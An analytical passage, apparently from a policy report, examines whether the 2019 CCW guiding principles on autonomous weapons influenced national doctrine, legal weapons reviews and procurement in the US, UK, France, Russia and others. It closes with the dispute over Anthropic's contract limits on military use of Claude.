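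The United States submitted an eleven-page commentary but reported no change in its own practice. It mostly proposed conclusions for the GGE to adopt, and the practices it described were older than the principles. Under (c), on human–machine interaction, it listed realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces that show clearly what a weapon is doing. A footnote traces these measures to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Under (f), on security, it quoted the same directive's requirement for safeties and anti-tamper mechanisms. Under (d), on accountability, its examples were a clear chain of command, military discipline and the investigation of incidents, which professional armies had long before 2019.

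The commentary is more specific about doctrine under principle (h), on using the technology to uphold the law. The United States wanted commanders and planners to apply this principle when they write strategies and conduct operations, and it asked the GGE to catalogue examples, such as munitions that deactivate themselves. This would change how staffs plan, but the United States had already made the same suggestions in a working paper in March 2018, five months before the first list of principles. The commentary does not name any practice that the United States adopted because of the 2019 text.

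### Brazil's roadmap

Brazil replied in August 2020 with a paper proposing four "paths" for the GGE. The paper is reprinted in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a volume from FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation.

On the first path, states would share their directives, rules of engagement and accountability measures, and help one another write domestic legislation and doctrine. On the second, a network of legal experts centred on the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research would look for gaps in the law. On the third, governments, companies and scientists would meet to discuss topics such as certification, procurement and legal benchmarks for AI engineers. On the fourth, officials from foreign and science ministries would compare national defence strategies, and regional defence meetings would issue political declarations.

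Brazil assigned several of the eleven principles to each of the four paths. Only (c) and (d) appear on all four, and Brazil called putting them into operation the "guiding thread" of its proposals. Principle (e), on weapons reviews, appears only on the first path.

Brazil wanted a new protocol, and argued that governments would build confidence and find common ground for one if they published their national rules. It also rejected the objection that the technology was too immature to regulate. Brazil argued that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were fully operational before states agreed on regimes for them, but autonomous weapons would keep changing for years, so it made no sense to wait for the technology to settle.

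Finland and France treated the principles as a finished text that each government could apply at home. Brazil also saw national doctrine as material that negotiators in Geneva could use to write binding rules, so the armed forces and the talks would influence each other. The roadmap is too early, and focuses too much on the GGE's own work, to show that any army changed its rules.

### The United States and Directive 3000.09

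The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported the following week that the directive's guidelines aim to make failures that cause unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The central rule requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This rule does not require a person to approve every target. A ship's defensive gun may fire by itself if someone who adequately understood the weapon and its surroundings decided to switch it on. How much judgement is appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances, an idea also found in principle (c). The phrase "human-machine interaction" also appears in the 2012 directive, in a list of possible causes of failure. The directive was issued seven years before the principles, so any influence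 at that stage was by the Pentagon on the Geneva talks.

The January 2023 revision passes the first of the four tests, because it came after 2019, but does poorly on the others. In its announcement, the Department of Defense restated the rule on human judgement and added that systems with AI must be consistent with the department's own AI Ethical Principles and responsible AI strategy. The revised directive does not cite the guiding principles. That alone proves little, since a document for American commanders and programme managers has no particular reason to cite the annex to a Geneva meeting report.

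The reasons officials gave are better evidence. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters that it was partly meant to bring the department's AI policies into the directive (Breaking Defense, 2023). In a Department of Defense article, another official called the update "a clarification, not a major change". By this account, the 2012 text was basically sound, but technology had advanced and the directive was due for some adjustments after ten years. These reasons are enough to explain the revision without the principles.

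Principle (b) did reach the American policy debate through a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. In April 2021 the center published proposed rules for using autonomous weapons in combat. Its *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) cites the 2019 agreement that human responsibility "must be retained", and credits it with moving the discussion on from the search for a definition. So people who advise the Pentagon knew the text and found it useful, but nothing in the 2023 directive suggests that this affected its content.

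In 2026 the Pentagon declared that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is close to the idea in (b) that accountability cannot pass to machines, but the statement, which appears in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, relies on Directive 3000.09 and not on anything agreed in Geneva. The Pentagon also overstated the directive when it claimed that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase normally means a person approves each attack, which the directive has never required.

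### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required the Pentagon to review it every year after that. The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI, and it attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. It mentions neither the CCW nor the guiding principles.

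The memorandum also does not use the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement is at least partly about keeping suppliers from overruling the government, since another part of the memorandum requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system or prevent its use. That aim has little to do with who answers for an unlawful attack, though a reader could see principle (d) in the wording.

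A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, because he was concerned about a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile put similar protections into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require by law both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

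The first of those phrases comes from the 2012 directive. The second resembles principle (b), though the Pentagon's own ethical principles also insist on human responsibility. Legislators feared that the government was about to weaken the human role, so this was an obvious occasion to invoke the guiding principles if they had become a recognised standard in Washington. Gallego and the committee used the Pentagon's vocabulary instead.

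The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so its requirements on human judgement are also unknown. Meanwhile, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials had received a timetable for setting it up.

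The United States has continued to present its own rules to the United Nations as the model. In its 2025 submission on military AI, it starts from the law of war, which it considers already applicable, and calls the Pentagon's policies and practices "the gold standard". This is consistent with its earlier praise for the guiding principles, because the United States never read them as requiring the Pentagon to do anything new.

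### Britain, France and other allies

In its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, two years before the principles, Britain promised that weapons would always operate under human control, as a guarantee of oversight and accountability. The Ministry of Defence changed that wording in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy on military AI. The policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

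This is the British change that the principles could most plausibly explain. Under principle (c), the extent of human–machine interaction depends partly on the operational context, and the ministry had called for more work on that subject in its letter of January 2021. But British officials helped to shape the discussion in Geneva, so they may have taken the idea there rather than brought it home. The American directive's phrase "appropriate levels" had also been available as a model for ten years.

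If principle (c) did have an effect here, it may have been to give the ministry a respectable reason to be less definite, which campaigners would not count as a success. The new phrase is more flexible than "always under human control", which is at least a clear promise. Article 36 objected that the policy gives no indication of how anyone should assess the human involvement, so it "could mean almost anything".

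The rest of the 2022 policy was developed domestically. The ministry worked with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, on five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United Kingdom said these principles govern any military use of AI. JSP 936, a defence-wide directive on dependable AI from November 2024, turns them into procedures, including ethical risk assessments and named senior officers responsible for AI. The risk assessments would satisfy guiding principle (g), but JSP 936 was written to carry out the 2022 policy.

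British diplomats cited the 2019 principles in *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, a United Kingdom statement to the GGE. The statement cited principle (a) by name, called it central to the group's mandate and welcomed its presence in almost all the proposals before the group. British diplomats and defence officials thus tended to cite different standards, suited to their different audiences.

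France's best-known document on autonomous weapons is an April 2021 opinion from the defence ethics committee, which the armed forces minister set up in 2020. The committee said France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It would allow lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, under conditions concerning command, control, competence, compliance and confidence.

The committee's emphasis on command and legal compliance matches principles (c) and (d), and it was well aware of the Geneva talks. Its main recommendation, however, goes further than the principles, which rule out no weapon. That recommendation also had a French source that predates the final GGE text. In an April 2019 speech, the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France refused to entrust decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. The committee supplied reasons and conditions for this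 already announced policy. It is an advisory body, so its opinion was not itself doctrine.

France is nevertheless a difficult case for the sceptical view, because its government had promoted the principles more actively than almost any other and told the GGE in 2020 that states could apply them at home. A French official might reasonably say that the opinion was part of applying them. But France had reached its position on fully autonomous weapons before it endorsed the principles. The same government helped to produce both the principles and the opinion, so they are better understood as two results of one policy than as cause and effect.

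The Netherlands and Australia also had their own positions by 2019. Two Dutch advisory councils recommended "meaningful human control" in 2015, and the government accepted the idea the following year. Australia submitted a paper to the GGE in March 2019 on its "system of control", the sequence of legal reviews, design standards, training, rules of engagement and orders through which it supervises any weapon. The 2018 list came before the paper and could have influenced how Australia presented the system, but it could hardly have influenced the system itself, because the paper describes arrangements already in place.

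### Where the shared language came from

Since 2019, allied governments have produced a series of closely similar documents on military AI. In them, the governments promise lawful use, human responsibility and careful testing, and the guiding principles contain some of the same commitments. However, most of the distinctive phrases in these documents come from a common source other than the Geneva principles.

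In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted its AI Ethical Principles, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that had worked on them since 2018. The board delivered its recommendations in October 2019, two weeks before the CCW parties endorsed the guiding principles. It consulted widely, and its members could have read the GGE's list. But its recommendations cover all military AI, including logistics and intelligence, and are written partly for engineers. For example, they require that an AI system have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that people be able to disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour, neither of which the guiding principles require.

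The six principles of responsible use in NATO's October 2021 AI strategy repeat both requirements almost word for word, and also repeat the Pentagon's demand for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Reliability, governability and traceability appear under the same names on both lists. NATO added lawfulness, which (a) also covers, but its members already had to obey humanitarian law, so it did not need to take that principle from the CCW. By the second test, copied wording, NATO's principles come from the Pentagon's.

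The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration repeats the requirements for well-defined uses and for deactivation, so most of its practical content has the same origin as NATO's.

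One sentence in the preamble appears to borrow from the 2019 principles, more clearly than any other passage in the allied documents. It calls for accountability, including through the use of military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Principle (d) also requires accountability, including through the operation of weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The law of war has long required forces to act under responsible command, so the phrase alone would be weak evidence of borrowing. But the two sentences also share a structure, and the United States took part in drafting both, so American officials probably reused the 2019 wording.

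American officials did not give the principles as a reason for the declaration. In March 2023 a journalist from Breaking Defense asked how the declaration built on the eleven guiding principles and other earlier texts. The State Department (2023) replied in writing that the declaration was "complementary to, but independent of" the GGE's work and built on existing Pentagon policy and practice. The department discussed a later American proposal in the GGE but did not mention the guiding principles.

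The department had an incentive to stress this independence. It wanted support from states that were tired of the deadlock in Geneva, and presenting a text on all military AI as a sequel to one on autonomous weapons would have made it look narrow. Even so, the department's explanation fits the wording of most of the declaration. Only one sentence of the text, which more than fifty governments later endorsed, seems to come from the principles.

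The Pentagon's text had practical advantages as a model. It could be more specific because only one government had to approve it, whereas the GGE needed the consent of Russia and the United States for every word. It also applied to any AI system, which made it more useful to ministries that were buying software for many purposes. And allies who expect to fight alongside American forces have good reason to adopt the standards those forces use.

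### Russia, China, India and Israel

Russia has cited the principles more explicitly, and followed their wording more closely, than the United States, Britain or NATO have in the defence policies discussed here. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, Russia stated that its legislation "fully provides for the guiding principles" and proposed that states exchange information on how they implement them. It also copied principle (g) nearly word for word, stating that assessing and reducing risks should be part of the "design, development, testing and deployment cycle" of new technologies in any weapon system.

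Russia's submission illustrates how little that test can show by itself. If existing legislation already provides for the principles, Russia had no need to change anything, and the submission names no law or rule adopted because of them. Russia uses the claim to argue that new restrictions are unnecessary. It rejects "meaningful human control" as a concept foreign to law and wants each state to choose its own methods of control. In a submission the year before, Russia applied the same reasoning to weapons reviews, which it considers a national matter.

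Principle (c) is broad enough to allow Russia's position. Russia accepts that weapons should allow intervention, but by a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which might not be a person. Russia also lists reliability, limits on targets and limits on the area of operation as forms of control. Other governments accept many of these measures, but Russia rejects any international standard for deciding whether they are sufficient.

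In 2022 Russia adopted a concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI, its nearest equivalent to Directive 3000.09. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako's analysis for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, describes it as internal guidance on human accountability. Mako writes that Russia bases its position in the GGE on the guiding principles and a March 2024 working paper. He is right about the arguments Russia makes, but they do not establish why it wrote the concept. Its national AI strategy of October 2019 and the demands of modern war are at least as likely as the guiding principles to have prompted it.

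Mako also compares the doctrine with events in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the operator keep control despite electronic jamming. Russia recommends this sort of human intervention in Geneva, yet its forces have used such drones to attack civilians deliberately. The problem in those attacks was the decision made by the person in control. Keeping humans responsible, as principle (b) requires, does not protect anyone if their commanders neither restrain nor punish them.

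China sent a commentary in 2020, and in a December 2021 position paper on military AI it called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to stop them at any time. These points are consistent with the principles, but in April 2018, four months before the GGE's first list, China had already described weapons that nobody can stop as unacceptable. China's public papers also offer little basis for judging whether its doctrine changed, because they are diplomatic documents and the rules its military applies to its own weapons remain largely secret.

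The list of submissions shows no individual commentary on the principles from India. In the September 2020 talks, India argued, with Israel, the United States and others, that a binding instrument would be counterproductive. In October 2024 its defence ministry published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces, based on reliability, security, transparency, fairness and privacy. These are the usual headings of civilian AI ethics, and nothing in them suggests that the framework drew on the 2019 text, which mentions neither fairness nor privacy.

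Israel sent a commentary. In the talks, it continued to argue that autonomous weapons have military and humanitarian benefits, including fewer human errors. It has published no general policy comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot compare an earlier version with a later one.

The table lists the main documents and the most likely explanation for each. "Trace" means a citation of the 2019 principles or wording close to theirs.

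| Document | Date | Trace of the principles | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | November 2012 | None possible, as it is older | Pentagon concern about unintended attacks |
| Australian paper on its "system of control" | March 2019 | Older than the final text, later than the 2018 list | Existing Australian procedures |
| Pentagon AI Ethical Principles | February 2020 | No citation; general overlap on responsibility | Defense Innovation Board's study, begun in 2018 |
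| French defence ethics committee's opinion | April 2021 | Overlap with (c) and (d) on command and legal compliance | French policy announced in April 2019 |
| NATO principles of responsible use | October 2021 | General overlap on law and responsibility | Pentagon principles of 2020, partly copied |
| Chinese position paper on military AI | December 2021 | General overlap on law and human control | Chinese position from 2018 |
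| UK *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | June 2022 | Possible echo of (c) in "context-appropriate" | British work on AI ethics; American "appropriate levels" |
| Russian concept on weapons with AI | 2022 | Uncertain; Russia later claimed that its legislation covers the principles | National AI strategy and military demand |
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | No citation | The directive's age and newer Pentagon AI policies |
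| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised in November | No citation; one sentence very close to (d) | Pentagon policy, with wording probably reused from (d) |
| Indian framework for trustworthy AI | October 2024 | None in its five headings | Civilian AI ethics |
| UK JSP 936 | November 2024 | Overlap with (g) on risk assessment | Implementation of the 2022 policy |
| Russian submission on military AI | 2025 | Explicit citation; near copy of (g) | Russia's case against new rules |
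| US memorandum NSPM-11 | June 2026 | None | Faster adoption of AI and control over suppliers |

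## Did the principles change how weapons are reviewed and bought?

The offices that test, check and buy weapons can change how they work even if doctrine stays the same. Three of the guiding principles concern those offices: (e) on legal review, (f) on hacking and proliferation, and (g) on assessing risk.

Take a drone that can recognise and attack armoured vehicles without a pilot. Countries organise procurement differently, but the drone would usually go through six stages:

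1. Requirement. The armed forces describe what they need, for instance a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. An officer who followed (g) would already ask what could go wrong if it chose targets alone.
2. Development. A company builds the drone and trains its software on images of vehicles. Principle (f) applies to protection against hacking, and (g) to gaps in the images.
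3. Testing. Engineers try the drone in different terrain and weather. This is part of the risk assessment under (g), and it also produces the evidence that lawyers need for (e).
4. Legal review. Lawyers decide whether international law forbids the drone in all circumstances, in some or in none, as (e) requires.
5. Purchase. The ministry signs a contract. Under (f) it should consider whether terrorists or other states could get hold of the drone, and it can put limits on resale into the contract.
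6. Fielding and updates. Units receive the drone, and the company later sends new software. Principle (g) covers deployment, and a large enough change may call for another review under (e).

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review a new weapon's legality while they study and develop it, as well as when they buy it, so the purchase order matters less than it seems. A lawyer who objects in the first year of development can get the design changed, but once production has begun, the only realistic choices are to restrict the weapon's use or reject it.

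Some armed forces no longer follow this sequence at all. In April 2026 the ICRC held a meeting in Kyiv on how to review weapons when many different groups develop, buy and modify them. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from a Harvard Law School research programme, reports that the discussion covered "non-traditional actors" and AI tools that support decisions.

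### What reviewers check

Colonel Damian Copeland, who directs operations and international law for the Australian Defence Force, describes the traditional legal review in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Lawyers first decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare under their national definition. Next they look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts it, as a CCW protocol does for blinding lasers. If they find none, they ask whether its effects would break a general rule, such as the ban on causing unnecessary suffering. Finally, they apply any extra limits in national policy.

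This procedure normally leaves out distinction, proportionality and precautions, because the soldier who fires the weapon has to apply those rules. That makes much more sense for a rifle than for the drone, whose software does part of the soldier's job.

Copeland therefore proposes an additional "functional" step. Reviewers would identify each targeting task that the software performs and the rules that govern it. They would obtain performance data and test the task in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactics, because the drone might pass in open desert and fail in a town. They would also determine how much human control the drone needs and confirm who is responsible for it.

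Good test results may not show whether a weapon can be used lawfully. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that developers often can't explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good record of telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". The training data may be biased or incomplete. A system that keeps learning in service may start to behave in ways nobody tested. An enemy could also alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. A reviewer who carries out principle (e) properly therefore needs the security evidence that principle (f) recommends, although the 2019 text does not connect the two.

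If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests strict conditions. A state could limit the weapon to defence or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control whenever it is deployed. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may have to conclude that the state cannot lawfully use the weapon.

### How many states review their weapons

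*Keeping up with conflict*, an article on the Australian policy site The Strategist, reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct weapons reviews. It appeared in July 2019, four months before the CCW parties endorsed the principles. Buchan gives the same figure in 2026, citing that article, and compares it with the more than 170 states that have joined Additional Protocol I. The number of known reviewers is therefore at most about a ninth of the protocol's membership, and at least one of them, the United States, never joined.

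The repeated figure doesn't show that the number stayed the same after 2019, since it is the same count quoted twice. Lists of participants in later work are slightly more informative. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) described the procedures of nine countries: the United States, New Zealand and seven in Europe, among them Britain, Germany and Norway. In April 2024, experts from eight states attended a meeting hosted by the Australian Defence Force in Sydney. Six of those states were in the 2017 compendium, and Australia was already on record as a reviewer in 2019. Only Singapore was new, and sending experts to a meeting does not prove that a country reviews its weapons.

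The report on that meeting, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024), concludes that the practice "remains far from universal". These specialists would probably have noticed if principle (e) had led many more states to adopt it.

Cost is one likely reason. Reviewers need technical descriptions, performance data and studies of effects on health and the environment. The Strategist noted that gathering this information becomes more expensive as weapons become more complex. SIPRI (2015) had made a similar point about autonomous weapons and saw it as a strong reason for states to share information. Principle (e) provided no money or expertise, so it did little to help small defence ministries with few lawyers.

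### New guidance on AI, and what prompted it

The method of review has changed more visibly than the number of reviewers, at least in Australia. Its defence force revised its internal guide in 2024, keeping a part on the traditional steps and adding one on the functional step for emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. In March 2024, Copeland wrote that the force would try out the new step over the next 12 to 24 months. He added that no state had publicly disclosed how it reviewed autonomous weapons until shortly before then.

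The revision came after 2019, but Copeland explains it by the protocol and by what the technology does, without mentioning the guiding principles. He had reached his main conclusion years earlier. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) concluded that the ICRC's established method was not sufficient for these weapons. They wanted reviewers to take a larger part in the study and development of a weapon, because AI and machine learning had made a late check inadequate.

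Other experts were working on the same problem before the principles were final. SIPRI had analysed the review of autonomous features in 2015. Article 36 (2016) wrote a briefing paper on it for the April 2016 CCW talks. The ICRC invited 13 countries to a three-day seminar on reviews in late 2018, and in 2019 it was updating its 2006 general guide. The ICRC's blog published two long posts on reviewing AI in March and April 2019, one of which listed 16 elements for reviewers to consider. SIPRI (2021) devoted a chapter of a study on autonomous weapons to legal reviews and legal advice. The later guidance seems to continue this work, and most of it would probably have appeared without principle (e).

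The case that the principles had an effect is strongest for the exchange of information between governments. When the GGE's chair asked in 2020 how states were putting the principles into practice, France recommended that states exchange information on their review procedures and define best practices together. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper on good practices to the GGE. The GGE's 2023 report also set out what reviews should consider, according to another article in the Lieber Institute's series.

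Outside the GGE, researchers condensed states' submissions on legal review into 18 points for discussion. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* reports that experts refined these into a list of elements of good practice at a first meeting in Sydney in March 2023. Australia convened further meetings in 2024. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Australia convened another in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts presented their national procedures.

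France used the principles as an occasion to ask for something that a small group of states later did. But the principles did not start the conversation, since the ICRC's 2018 seminar had the same purpose and Argentina and the Netherlands were already calling for more exchange in 2019. They may have helped to keep it going.

Experts still disagree about how long a review should last. The Australian guide extends it over a weapon's whole life. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if the state modifies it to attack an enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. A system that keeps learning is harder to classify because it changes without anybody deciding to modify it. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons for guidance on when such learning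 should trigger another review. Principle (e) mentions only a "new" weapon and leaves this open.

### What secrecy hides, and what it does not

Reviews usually take place in secret, and governments often classify the results. Buchan accepts that national security can justify this secrecy, but notes that it makes outsiders doubt whether states conduct reviews rigorously or at all. A reviewer could have refused a weapon after consulting principle (g) without anyone outside the ministry knowing. For most states, then, the lack of a documented effect doesn't show that the principles had none.

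There is some evidence that the principles did not change American reviews. Like Article 36, principle (e) covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". "Means" includes equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan argues that this includes software that recommends targets to human analysts, such as Israel's Lavender. The United States, however, requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. If it had treated (e) as a new commitment, it would have had to widen its reviews, and according to Buchan's account of its law of war manual, it has not.

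An American lawyer would answer that (e) refers only to obligations states already have, and that the United States has none under the protocol. The United States also told the GGE that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". The lawyer's reading of (e) is fair, and it means that (e) had no effect on the scope of American reviews, which is a firmer conclusion than silence alone would allow.

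### Do any purchasing rules cite the principles?

No published tender, contract or acquisition rule appears to cite the guiding principles. Secrecy explains this less well than it explains the silence about reviews. Weapons contracts are often confidential, but governments publish many of their tenders and most of their general purchasing rules because companies need them to bid. A ministry that wanted suppliers to follow principles (f) or (g) would have good reason to tell them.

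The European Union has a published rule on autonomous weapons, but it isn't based on the principles. Its April 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for research and development between 2021 and 2027, denies funding to lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage people. The GGE had declined to adopt that kind of language, and the European Parliament had voted for the exclusion in April 2019, before the principles were final. Unlike any of the eleven principles, the rule has a direct financial consequence.

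Britain had a working review system before 2019 and has since added rules on AI. By 2016 the Ministry of Defence had said publicly, in a statement Buchan quotes, that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. On paper, this policy already covered a software update that gave an old missile new targeting functions, so principle (e) could add nothing to it.

Under JSP 936, the directive that carries out Britain's own policy on military AI, a company that sells AI to the British forces now faces questions about ethical risk that it might not have faced in 2018. Principle (g) recommends questions of this kind, but the principles are at most a distant influence on them.

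### The United States: senior review and Replicator

The Pentagon has an approval procedure for autonomous weapons in addition to the ordinary legal review. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials consider factors such as testing, safeguards against tampering and the results of the legal review.

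Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

This procedure would satisfy principles (e), (f) and (g) rather well, but it dates from 2012, so it can't be a result of them. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues that the directive already supplies the sort of rules that the United Nations General Assembly has called for, because it covers design and development as well as use and gives duties to offices throughout the department. It is unclear how strictly those offices apply it. The Pentagon publishes no list of the weapons that have gone through the senior review, so outsiders cannot count how many the officials approved, altered or refused.

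Replicator, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, was the first large test of buying such systems quickly. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million on it in the 2024 fiscal year and asked for a similar amount for 2025. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds of systems. Hicks presented the programme as a way to avoid slow procurement, and its purpose did not come from the Geneva principles. Not every Replicator drone was an autonomous weapon in the directive's sense, since many autonomous systems only navigate by themselves and leave the choice of target to a person.

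### Faster buying in 2026

On 1 July 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put all its unmanned and autonomous systems under one portfolio manager who reports to the deputy secretary. The stated aim was to speed up development, procurement and fielding "at scale", according to the announcement reproduced in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The office took authority from the army, navy and other services, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

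By early November the office had supplied more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems to Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. A Department of War statement carried by Newsroom America put the investment at about $782 million, which works out to roughly $31,000 per system. The total includes different kinds of equipment, so we can't tell from it how many of the systems can choose targets without a person, but it does show how much the pace of supply had increased since Replicator.

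The pressure for speed also affects the review process. On 5 November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that bring down drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and notify a joint task force. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

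The memo still requires military offices to send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel, now through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected copy drops an earlier line under which a particular deputy general counsel would help coordinate a "fielding review". A footnote attributes the changes to the removal of references to the deputy's post, so they don't show that the Pentagon has abolished that review. But an official who holds up a request must now explain the delay, which may put pressure on a lawyer who wants another month of tests.

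The memo doesn't violate principle (g), which leaves each state to judge how much risk is acceptable. A government has still assessed the risks if it weighs them against the danger of waiting. Moyes valued (g) because states could read it broadly, but the Pentagon has shown that a broad reading can also favour speed.

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could centralise purchasing further. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*) and is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that officials must confer with Congress by the end of December 2026 about giving the command authority to buy equipment, and that under the implementation memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. In her account, the memo gives dates but no budget. The command's official mission is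 to build affordable unmanned forces quickly. It does not mention legal review or risk assessment, although other rules still require both.

### Anthropic's contract terms

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to impose a stricter limit than any of the eleven principles. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was willing to let Claude support military operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or killing without a human decision. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, as Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) recounts.

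In March 2026, after months of negotiation failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security under two laws. The step was unprecedented, and the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result. President Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to do no business with the company.

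The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and saw no retaliation. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

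Anthropic's terms were a deeper commitment than the guiding principles, in the sense Downs and his colleagues give "deeper", because they required the Pentagon to give up something it wanted. The Pentagon's reaction is good evidence of that. It spent months trying to remove the terms and then accepted two lawsuits over them, whereas it praised the principles in 2020 and never had to ask anyone to change them.

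It is less clear that the terms prevented any weapon from being built or used. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, which *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats as central to her ruling. A supplier's refusal therefore works only while the buyer can't find an equally good product from a company with looser terms. A drone that recognises tanks can also run on much smaller, more specialised software than a general-purpose model like Claude, so the terms are very unlikely to have affected most of the 25,000 systems sent to Central Command.

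The limit on weapons was not necessarily permanent either. Anthropic's stated reason for it was that AI is not yet reliable enough to use in weapons safely, which could change as the technology improves. Its objection to domestic surveillance is based on fundamental rights, not reliability.

The government also made an argument about reliability. Hegseth warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, and Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, took the warning seriously. Both sides were assessing risk, as principle (g) recommends, but they disagreed about which risk was worse and who should decide, and the principles don't settle either question.

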